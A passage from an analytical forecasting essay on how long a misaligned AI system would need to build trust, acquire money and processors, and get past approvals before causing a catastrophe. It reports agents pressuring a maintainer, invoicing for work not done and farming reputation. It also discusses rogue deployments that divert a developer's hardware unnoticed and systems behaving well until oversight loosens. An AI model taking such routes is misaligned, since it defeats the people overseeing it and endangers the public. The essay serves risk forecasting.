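An AI agent working around the clock at human speed could do this much work in six weeks to four months. Much of the work was also simple. Przymus and Durieux found that most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translation, and that only eight changes were malicious. Current systems could probably handle most of the routine part, but they could not make a volunteer read patches faster. If an agent started in December 2026 and gained trust as slowly as Jia Tan did at xz, it would get direct access in February 2028 and reach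 the final step in April 2029. Even if a forecaster treated all 3,000 hours as a single task, the capability date would be October 2028, so the wait would still determine when the plan ended. This is consistent with the view that the outside world sets the pace.

Persuasion may have shortened the wait. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* says the attacker probably invented the complaining accounts to make Collin give up some control, and that this worked. How much time it saved is uncertain, because Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches before the first complaint, and had written that Jia Tan might get a bigger role before most of the later complaints arrived. He was also running an unpaid project with little time to spare, and might have welcomed help anyway.

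The plan took so long that a change to another Linux component nearly ruined it. A programmer proposed the change five days after the altered release, and the component's developers accepted it within a week. The change would apparently have blocked the attack, so Jia Tan had to hurry to spread the altered version before it took effect. Meanwhile, Freund noticed that logins were using too much processing power, looked for the cause, and found the back door 33 days after the altered release. Nobody had exposed Jia Tan in the 28 months before that release. Leaving the revealing step until last had kept the risk of discovery low, as the previous section would predict. GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended Jia Tan's account the day Freund raised the alarm.

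This is one case, and the public knows about it only because Freund caught it. Other attackers may have gained similar access faster, or given up after years of trying.

### A reputation built in days

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name Kai Gritun made a much faster start. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the agent's GitHub profile was created on February 1. Within days it had proposed 103 changes to 95 projects, and CSO Online counts 23 accepted changes across 22 projects. The agent also emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database program PouchDB. It told him it was an AI, which its profile did not mention, and offered to start with small tasks.

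Lawson works for Socket, which sells security tools. Socket called the agent's behavior "reputation farming" and warned that trust could now build up much faster than it had at xz. The company has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the first step was faster: Kai Gritun waited days for an accepted change, compared with about three months for Jia Tan.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Jia Tan needed to succeed at one particular project with an overworked maintainer, while Kai Gritun sent proposals to 95 projects and could succeed at any of them. Even if all the accepted changes came from those proposals, about three-quarters of the projects had accepted nothing at the time of Socket's count.

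Accepting a patch also requires less trust than giving someone control, because a reviewer can judge the patch without knowing anything about its author. CSO Online does not report that any project let Kai Gritun make changes without review, as Jia Tan could after 14 months. The agent had produced some useful work and a lot of visible activity, but there is no evidence that it had gained authority. The case shows that trying many projects at once can shorten the first stage of earning trust, but it is unknown whether the later stages can shrink as much.

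Another AI agent tried pressure that month and failed. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, closed its proposal, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh was alarmed, but he publicized the attempt instead of giving in. At xz, the complaints came from several apparently human users, which was probably more persuasive than an attack from an openly artificial account.

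Visible activity may also become less convincing as AI makes it easier to produce. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that maintainers were receiving large numbers of AI-written security reports that lacked details and did not identify real flaws. A volunteer who can no longer read everything might ignore newcomers altogether, and an agent with good work to offer would then wait longer than a person did in 2021.

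### A week of messages from an AI

The experimental evidence on personal trust is better. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks or months befriending someone online before persuading them to put money into a fake investment.

The researchers asked volunteers to text two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. Both partners followed the same general plan for building a platonic friendship, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

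Participants trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The difference was clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher on reliability, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The evidence is therefore weaker for plans that need someone to delegate important work, which might depend more on reliability than on affection.

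The AI also got more people to do what it asked. About 46% (roughly ten people) installed the app it suggested, while 18% (roughly four) installed the one the human suggested. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but a rough test that treats the two results as independent gives about a one-in-ten chance of a gap at least this large from luck alone. The AI also suggested a productivity tool while the human suggested a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool.

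The human partners were recruited from a university, had six hours of training, and lacked the experience of professional scammers. The AI agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can match an ordinary person at this kind of conversation, but weaker evidence that it can beat a professional.

The required minimum was less than two hours with each partner over the week, although many people talked for longer. Hall's lowest threshold for a casual friendship is 40 hours, so people evidently grant small favors after much less time. That fits the view that a capable system can avoid a long wait, but the human partners also got some people to comply within a week. The request, installing a harmless app, was also minor. The experiment does not show whether an AI could shorten the weeks or months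 that real scammers spend before asking for large sums.

It also suggests that personal trust can survive small mistakes. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, and people accepted a simple excuse. Some briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. This counts slightly against the view that waits make plans much harder, at least over the course of a week.

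Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% made first contact with scam victims and built trust. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described an AI that ran the trust-building stage on its own. Cost was the main obstacle, since forced labor was still cheaper than AI. The operations also left the final request for money to their most skilled people, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation.

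### One person or a particular office

Scammers do not need any particular victim, so they drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, and concentrate on the rest. The time a successful scam takes therefore reflects the people who are easiest to win over. An AI system could use the same method on a larger scale if its plan needed any willing helper, but not if it needed a specific official.

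If 1% of people would grant a request after a week of contact, and they decide independently, the chance of success depends almost entirely on how many people could grant it.

| Who has to agree | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Any one of 1,000 people | Over 99.99% |
| Any one of five officials | 4.9% |
| One particular official | 1% |
| Two particular officials | 0.01% |

The wait for the 1,000 people is a week, and copies of the agent can share the work. A week will almost never be enough to win the trust of two particular officials, and a failed attempt may make both more careful.

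Approaching many people is also risky, because anyone who refuses could report the contact. If 990 people refused and each had a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 63%. Experience with scams suggests the real chance could be lower. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught. In their tests, three widely used content filters also correctly identified none of 250 AI-written romance-scam conversations, because each message looked friendly. But investigators would presumably work much harder on a report of a plot to kill millions of people.

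xz looked like an institution, since major Linux systems relied on it, but one volunteer could decide whom to trust. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), an account of a meeting on software security in industry, participants blamed this reliance on one main maintainer for making his trust easy to win. One participant's organization now assumes that any change could be malicious, whoever wrote it, and others agreed with that approach.

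If a policy gives every change the same scrutiny, two years of good behavior gain an attacker very little. The attacker no longer has a reason to wait, but has to deceive a careful reviewer every time, which makes the task harder. Such a policy would therefore delay the capability date and shorten the time between that date and the arrival date.

Other organizations care more about who is behind the software. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a government meeting where participants stressed identifying the people who develop and supply software and deciding whether to trust them. To pass such a check, an AI system would need a convincing human identity or a person willing to act for it. The Linux Foundation has also warned projects about unknown people who ask to become maintainers, especially when other unknown accounts endorse them. Projects that follow this advice would probably take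 longer than xz did to give a newcomer control. Some institutions, such as medical regulators that require a period of supervised use, may not let persuasion shorten the wait.

The evidence favors the view that the outside world determines how quickly a particular institution's trust can be gained. The 14 months it took at xz are a reasonable starting estimate for a small project with one tired maintainer, but probably too short for a bank or a ministry. If any willing person will do, forecasters should allow weeks for a small favor and months for a large one.

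### Trust that comes with deployment

An AI system may not have to earn trust from strangers if people already use it. For example, many of the scam workers who used ChatGPT pasted in a victim's messages, sometimes the entire conversation, although these were records of a crime. Their managers did worry about surveillance, and told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear that the Chinese government was watching. But the scammers trusted ChatGPT enough to use it every day, so they began each new session already trusting it.

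People can also become attached to an AI they know is an AI. Gressel and colleagues cite earlier research in which users formed deep one-sided bonds with conversational AI, and other studies in which models with hidden aims influenced people's opinions and decisions. If someone already talks to an AI companion every evening, the hours that Hall counted may have passed before any plan begins. A misaligned system in that position could ask for a favor at once. Existing trust removes the wait entirely, which is the strongest support here for the view that a capable system avoids most waits.

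But it covers only what people already let the system do. The scam operations let AI write messages but kept the decisive conversations for senior staff. Similarly, a system that is allowed to draft a payment request may again need a record of good work before it is allowed to send the money. How long that takes varies greatly, since some companies have given agents with almost no record access to live business data.

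Deployed systems can also lose trust all at once. GitHub could stop Jia Tan by suspending one account, but if investigators caught a widely used model doing something similar, its developer could withdraw every copy the same day, including copies that had done nothing suspicious. A system that relies on inherited trust starts sooner than Jia Tan did, but one copy's mistake could make every copy lose access.

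## How fast money and computing hardware can be gathered

An AI system that escaped, or that its developer shut out, would have to pay for its own computing power. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examines a scenario in which AI agents obtain a copy of the model they run on, make money, spend it on processors and run more copies while avoiding shutdown.

METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents gathering money and computing hardware on a large scale. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for one common kind of business fraud would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It did not expect basic identity checks to stop them from getting processors. Gaming processors, which anyone can buy in a shop, made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running AI models.

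At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour, $200 million a year would keep about 7,600 high-end AI processors running. But METR's income estimate is for an operation that is already large. It does not cover how long agents would need to reach that size, and an arrival date depends on that wait.

### What tests of replication have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench (2025) to test the skills that replication requires, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access.

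AISI warns that the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and that a real attempt would have to complete several in a row without being detected. For example, an attempt with four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success, would succeed 13% of the time.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It counts RepliBench as weak evidence that AI systems lack this ability, and a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that they have it. RepliBench covers many separate tasks, while Pan and colleagues tested a few longer scenarios. Neither showed an AI system sustaining itself without human help through a realistic series of obstacles.

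When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it judged that systems developed over the next six months were unlikely to acquire, maintain and defend the resources they would need. It expected their time horizons to stay below 20 hours, and noted that agents which could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The best systems now have horizons of about 40 hours, so the argument from time horizons no longer applies. METR never claimed that a 20-hour horizon would be enough to secure these resources, however, so current systems may still lack that ability.

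A system that stays inside an AI company needs much less money and hardware. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Such a deployment would use processors that are already installed and paid for.

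### How long money takes to grow

If a sum of money grows at a constant rate, the wait for a larger sum is

time = ln(target ÷ start) ÷ growth rate

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an AI system has $10,000 and needs $100 million. The target is 10,000 times the start, and ln(10,000) is about 9.21. Money that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.693 per year, so the wait is 13.3 years. If it doubles every month, the wait is 13.3 months.

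| Starting sum | Money doubles every year | Money doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 13.3 years | 13.3 months |
| $1 million | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |

As with task horizons, the size of the target matters less than the rate of growth. Raising the target from $100 million to $1 billion lengthens the wait by only a quarter, while halving the growth rate doubles it. The formula probably gives too early a date for large targets, since a trading strategy that doubles $10,000 in a month may not do the same with $10 million if there are too few buyers and sellers.

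Income from selling labor, by contrast, depends on the number of copies at work. If 1,000 copies each earned $20 an hour after costs and worked around the clock, they would make $100 million in about seven months. But they would need customers for almost nine million hours of work a year. They would also compete with anyone who rents a similar model, so the price of work that AI can do should fall toward the cost of running the AI.

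### Businesses run by AI agents

Several groups have let AI agents run real businesses. Most of the businesses lost money.

In *Project Vend* (2025), one of the more successful cases, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the agent into selling goods below cost. Newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer eliminated most of the loss-making weeks. The shop also expanded to New York and London. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves, approved purchases and stepped in when the agents made mistakes, such as planning to sign an onion contract that US law forbids.

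The profits were very small. In one message, an agent acting as chief executive reported revenue of $2,649 toward a goal of $15,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by mid-2026 Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, doubted that people could run a vending machine much better than agents could. Petersson added that agents do better in simpler businesses. Andon Labs had moved on to a café in Sweden and a shop in San Francisco, where an agent interviewed and hired staff.

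Andon Market, an AI-run shop in San Francisco, opened with $100,000. Five months later it had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. If it kept losing about $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last another seven or eight months.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which seven leading models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None made any revenue. One invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another sent so much spam that a recipient complained in public. Running the models cost about $2,800, more than their combined starting money. If the agents had paid for their own computing power, they would typically have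 run out of money after about two days.

The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which tested some of the strongest models available. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses at the end of November, with $1,000 per business and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money.

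| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent little. Three days is a very short time to judge a new business, and many businesses started by people would also be losing money by then. The rules also barred agents from pitching products to strangers, which is how many small firms find their first customers. The results are better evidence of how quickly agents can start earning than of how much they could earn in a year. GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated year of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with about $15,500, but simulated customers do not have to discover a business before buying from it.

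The need to find people willing to pay also limited the agents in AI Village, a public project in which several agents pursue a goal together. They raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, even though the later agents were much more capable, as Tekofsky notes in *More capable AI, less money raised*. Most donations had come from people who were following the project, and in 2026 fewer people followed it and the agents could no longer chat with them.

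Forecasters can't yet derive a positive growth rate from these tests, and the formula gives no date if the rate is zero or negative. The shop in Anthropic's office went from a loss to a small profit within months, but that doesn't show that an agent can keep doubling its money, as the $100 million target requires.

### One theft in place of years of growth

Theft can replace the whole period of growing a small sum into a large one. On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Investigators traced the attack back to February 4, 17 days earlier, when the hackers gained access to a developer's computer at a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. Growing $10,000 into $1.5 billion would take about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year.

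The hackers' full preparation took much longer than that. North Korean groups had been stealing cryptocurrency for years and had built up skills, tools and ways of moving stolen funds. Their income was very uneven. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that they stole about $2 billion in 2025, so this one theft brought in roughly three-quarters of the year's total.

The growth formula does not fit income like this, so it is better to estimate how long a group would wait for its first success. Suppose an attempt takes two months and has a 5% chance of working. A group making six attempts in a row would have a 26% chance of at least one success within a year. Ten teams working in parallel could make 60 attempts in that year, which would raise the chance to 95% if the attempts were independent. They probably would not be, because exchanges warn each other and repair weaknesses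 after an attack.

The best public measurements of what AI agents could steal come from simulations. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested agents on copies of programs that hold cryptocurrency. The agents took $4.6 million in simulated funds from programs that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. In 2,849 recent programs with no known flaws, the agents found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total, and one model's search cost $3,476. Theft was barely profitable for those models unless a program had a large weakness. Those models are now a year old, and AI systems have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws, so the figures are closer to a lower bound than to a current estimate.

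Stolen money is also hard to spend. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published addresses linked to the thieves and asked exchanges to refuse transactions involving those addresses. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the funds, that 4% were frozen and that 28% had "gone dark". Chainalysis found that North Korean groups usually take about 45 days to launder the money from a large theft.

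The untraceable share was worth about $400 million, four times the target in the worked example, so two months might have been enough if sellers would take the money. A company that sells processors worth $100 million usually wants to know who the buyer is and where the equipment will go, and a thief has to pass those checks while the police are looking for the money.

### Renting, buying and building hardware

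Renting is the fastest way for an AI system to get more processors. An approved customer can start using a few cloud processors within minutes, but larger orders need a reservation. Amazon lets customers reserve up to 64 servers, with up to 512 processors in total, for up to six months, and takes bookings up to eight weeks ahead. Supply can run out, though. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that cloud processors were sold out.

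*Buying* takes months, because most processors are sold before they are made. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, says that making and packaging a chip can take up to 26 weeks. A new customer may also have to wait for a place in the queue. By October 2025, SK Hynix had already sold all the memory it would produce in 2026, including the kind that AI processors need. The six-month delivery in the earlier example is therefore plausible for a large order, and perhaps optimistic when demand is high.

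Building a data center usually takes two to three years, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy and AI* (2025). In a 2025 analysis of the largest US sites, Epoch AI found or projected that they would take one to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Supplying the electricity can take longer than constructing the building. According to the IEA, a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

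Even the most experienced chipmaker is slow to build new factories. C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, told investors in January 2026 that a factory takes two to three years to build. He expected the record investment in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027.

| Hardware | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| A few rented processors | Minutes to days |
| Hundreds of rented processors | Days to about two months, if any are available |
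| A large order of new processors | Six months to a year or more |
| A large data center | One to 3.6 years |
| A new transmission line | Four to eight years |
| A new chip factory | Two to three years, plus time to reach full production |

Some of these waits can overlap, since a company can order processors while it puts up the building.

### The fastest large build so far

Elon Musk's company xAI says it built Colossus, a computer in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia processors, in 122 days in 2024 and doubled its size in another 92. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said a project of this kind would normally take three years to plan and a year to install.

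xAI saved time mainly by avoiding waits. It moved into an empty appliance factory instead of constructing a building. The local grid could not yet supply enough power, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers, which later led to a dispute over permits. Musk could also draw on orders his other companies had placed. CNBC reported in June 2024 that he had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of processors reserved for Tesla.

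The 122 days leave out the time xAI spent raising billions of dollars and securing the processors. An unknown buyer with the same money would probably have taken longer. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the processors alone would cost $3 billion, so the full amount stolen from Bybit would pay for only half of them. Colossus gives a reasonable estimate of how fast a rich, well-connected organization can install hardware that already exists or is about to leave the factory, but not of how fast anyone can get new chips made.

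### When money cannot buy access

Some buyers cannot get processors even when they can pay for them. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" (law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such data centers abroad to run Nvidia chips they could not import.

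The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Offering more money would not help Moonshot, because the data center's owner needs the license. The rule could delay a plan that works through a Chinese company by months, or block one of its steps. It would affect a small rental elsewhere much less, because it targets a particular group of customers and large amounts of computing power.

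### Using what is already installed

An AI system that takes over installed processors does not have to pay for them, wait for delivery or build a data center. In practice, it would also skip the license. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the processors first used in Colossus. A plan that needed 100,000 H100s would use less than 1% of that capacity.

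The wait then depends on access to hardware. A system that already runs on its developer's computers might divert some capacity at once, but it would have to keep the amount small because owners monitor how busy their processors are. A training run that needs a tenth of a company's processors for three months is much harder to hide than a few agents that run for a day. Installed hardware is therefore best suited to plans that need little computing. A system that needs a large share of a data center has to gain control of it openly or deceive its owners for months.

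### Robots and factories

In scenarios where AI systems must survive without people, something has to repair power plants and make new chips. Killing a large number of people, the standard in the November 2025 forecast, may require neither. A forecaster should decide which outcome the date refers to before adding years for industry.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimate how fast an automated industry could grow. They expect three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers and make them more productive. Then robots replace the workers, and factories build more robots and more factories. If AI did all the mental work using today's physical technology, they think this industry could double about once a year. In the last stage, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, although nobody has built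 one.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure. From standard data on US industry, he estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The agreement gives some support to a one-year doubling time as a starting point. But both estimates assume that full automation has already happened, so they leave out the time needed to reach it.

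Growing from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes ten doublings, or ten years at a constant one-year doubling time. If experience made each doubling 20% shorter than the last, the total would fall to about four and a half years. In *AI 2027*, the robot build-up takes only about a year because governments and companies convert existing factories. An AI system without their cooperation would start with far fewer factories and need several more doublings.

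### Which waits skill and money can shorten

Skill has the largest effect on the wait for money. A more capable system could earn faster or steal a large sum at once, so the 13 years in the worked example could shrink to months. The system could do less to shorten the weeks before stolen funds become usable, because exchanges and investigators control part of that delay.

Money shortens the wait for hardware that someone has already made. A buyer can pay for a place further up the queue, an existing building or a temporary power supply, all of which helped xAI. Skill also shortens the wait, since careful planning lets more of the work happen in parallel. Neither money nor skill gives a buyer a legal right to processors that a government has refused to license.

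More money can pay for more new chips, transmission lines and chip factories, and better engineering can shorten the wait for each somewhat, but on current evidence a chip still takes months and a factory years. AI may eventually improve the methods, as Amodei expects in biology. Until it does, forecasters have good reason to keep most of these waits in their schedules, however capable the AI is.

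How long gathering money and hardware delays a catastrophe depends on how much hardware the plan needs. Renting a few hundred processors might take days or weeks, and using the AI developer's own machines might cause no delay at all. If the plan needs a new data center, a forecaster should allow at least four months, even if the money and processors are already available, and more often one to three years. Only a plan that requires expanding the world's supply of chips or robots involves a delay of several years that neither skill nor money can remove.

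## How far replies, approvals and physical processes can be hurried

An AI system with enough money and hardware may still have to wait for a reply, a signature or the result of an experiment. How long it waits can depend on a person's attention, an organization's calendar, a minimum period set by law, or a physical or biological process.

| What sets the wait | Example | Typical length | What can shorten it |
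|---|---|---|---|
| A person's attention | Reply to an email | 47 minutes (median) or 19 hours (average) | A better reason to reply, or an AI agent that answers for the person |
| An organization's calendar | US federal budget | About eight months from the president's request to the start of the financial year | Emergency spending |
| A legal minimum | Notice before a US drug trial | 30 days | Early consent from the regulator |
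| A biological process | Two doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, plus follow-up | Nearly three months | A one-dose vaccine, or less follow-up |

In *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015), more than 90% of email replies arrived within a day, but a few took so long that the average was about 25 times the median. The average is the better guide for a plan with many exchanges. Ten replies in a row would take about eight hours at the median but eight days at the average. Both figures exclude unanswered messages, and strangers probably wait longer than people who already write to each other. An AI system can send its own answers within seconds, so nearly all the delay comes from the recipients. Most of it would disappear if they let AI agents answer too.

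The US president is due to send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February, for a fiscal year that starts on October 1. An office that misses one request may have to wait 20 months for new money. Congress can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 it passed the CARES Act, worth over $2 trillion, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19.

Some legally required waits can be shortened if the agency is willing to hurry. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object but can let the trial start sooner. The FDA can also finish reviewing a new drug before the usual ten months, which is only a target.

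### How COVID-19 vaccines arrived in eleven months

Vaccine development normally involves all four kinds of wait. It typically takes 10 to 15 years, and the record before COVID-19 was about five, for mumps, according to *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine*. Researchers settled the design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine on January 13, 2020, within two days of China sharing the virus's genetic sequence. The first shots for the US public, of a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, came 336 days later. By the end of 2020, at least ten vaccines had some form of authorization, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

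The table compares Moderna's dates with the usual durations. *Preparing for COVID-19 exit strategies* gives the usual durations for research and trials, and *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* gives the 63-day figure.

| Stage | Usual time | Moderna's vaccine | What saved time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, and tests on cells and animals | 4 to 7 years | 63 days | Earlier work on related viruses and similar vaccines |
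| Trials on people | About 2 years | 8.5 months | Overlapping phases, with faster reviews between them |
| Regulator's decision | 6 to 10 months | 18 days | Emergency authorization |
| Large-scale production | Mostly after the trials | Began during the trials | Government money |

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors on the federal vaccine program, describes how companies overlapped stages of vaccine development. Vaccine trials normally have three phases, each with more volunteers than the last. Every company that had reached the third phase by January 2021 started it before finishing the first. At least half of the six companies in the program began human trials before completing certain animal studies. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing results before the third phase, but this time it took three weeks. This suggests that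 most of the usual six months was probably not spent on necessary review work.

Two companies told GAO that developers usually take the stages one at a time partly to limit their financial risk, since later trials are especially expensive and early results show whether they are worth funding. Government money removed much of that reason to wait. By the end of 2020, federal agencies had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* gives a figure of more than $18 billion, which includes the purchase of hundreds of millions of doses before the trials ended. The government risked paying for doses nobody could use, but the vaccine worked, so the first shots came three days after authorization.

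Production still fell behind. The program aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. One factory waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that were normally ready to ship within one, because manufacturers around the world wanted the same supplies. Speeding up one step can lengthen the wait for another, which is a risk for any plan that hurries everything at once.

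The companies could not shorten the time volunteers' bodies took to respond. Pfizer's two doses were 21 days apart and Moderna's 28, and regulators wanted about two months of follow-up for a typical volunteer. For Pfizer's vaccine, the two waits total about 82 days, a quarter of the project's 336 days. By Amdahl's law, doing everything else instantly would have made the project only about four times faster. Approval in two months, which Amodei suggests was possible, would have required less follow-up or a different kind of trial.

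Even this wait could be shortened without making the immune system work faster. Regulators chose to accept about two months of follow-up for the emergency authorizations, while a full license normally requires at least six. Janssen, another company in the program, avoided the gap between doses by developing a vaccine that needed only one.

### Help that a covert plan would lack

Published knowledge is the easiest part of this success to reuse. Research on earlier coronaviruses had already shown which part of the virus a vaccine should target. One company had more than ten earlier animal safety studies of the technology behind its vaccine. An AI system working in secret could read much of this research, although companies keep some results private.

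Most of the other help required publicity. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 volunteers at 152 sites in six countries in three months. The US government gave 18 supply contracts priority over other orders, sped up visas for foreign technicians and arranged for 16 military staff to work in quality control at two factories. The FDA also published guidance on how companies could go faster. People carrying out a secret plan could not ask for any of this help without explaining what it was for.

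The program also backed six vaccines at once in case some failed. A secret plan could include several approaches too, but that would increase the risk of discovery.

A group working covertly would not have to prove that its methods were safe, but it would still have to find out whether they worked. The usual estimate of 10 to 15 years is too long for a determined group with knowledge and money, but 11 months is too short for a group that has to hide.

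An AI system with official support, as in *AI 2027*, could receive priority supplies, public money and quick approvals for its plan. The 2020 vaccines are therefore a better guide to how fast that plan could proceed than to how fast a fugitive system's could.

### Gates that count cases

Some approvals depend on how many cases an institution has seen, not how many days have passed. Vaccine trials work partly this way, because researchers need enough infections to compare vaccinated volunteers with the rest. Pfizer's main result used 170 infections, which took 110 days to accumulate from the start of enrollment. With half as many volunteers, this would have taken roughly twice as long at a constant infection rate. But the analysis counted only infections that began at least a week after the second dose, so even with more volunteers the wait would have been at least four weeks.

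ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a pilot with the same structure, which Nolla Health started in Utah on October 5, 2026. Its AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, and oversight loosens in stages. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each case afterwards. Physicians then check a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a person.

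The first two stages must also last at least four and eight weeks. This gives a simple rule:

time in a stage = the longer of (minimum period) and (patients required ÷ new patients per week)

The table assumes that the second stage ends with the 500th patient overall.

| New patients per week | First stage (100 patients) | Second stage (400 more) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 weeks | 40 weeks | 50 weeks |
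| 25 | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 50 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 500 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |

At ten patients a week, the two stages would take almost the whole pilot, which KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports will last a year. Raising the rate to 50 a week would save 38 weeks. Raising it further would save no more time, and the third stage cannot begin before December 28.

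A more capable AI system would also lose less time to failed tests. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If the state judged the first stage on 100 independent cases, a system that physicians agreed with 97% of the time would meet the 95% target in about 92% of such tests, while one they agreed with 91% of the time would meet it in only about 10%. A deceptive system that behaved well until it had passed would save time in the same way.

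Utah's earlier pilot shows that requiring review of a fixed number of cases does not guarantee that the review ends quickly. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions. Clinicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. At five minutes each, those reviews would take about 21 hours per class. Yet Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were still reviewing every case after seven months.

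Low volume may explain part of the delay. A class would take five weeks to reach 250 renewals at 50 a week, and 50 weeks at five a week. Physicians also agreed with only 91% of the renewals that the AI system recommended in the first five months, or 97% when a second physician's opinion was counted. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but the office wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

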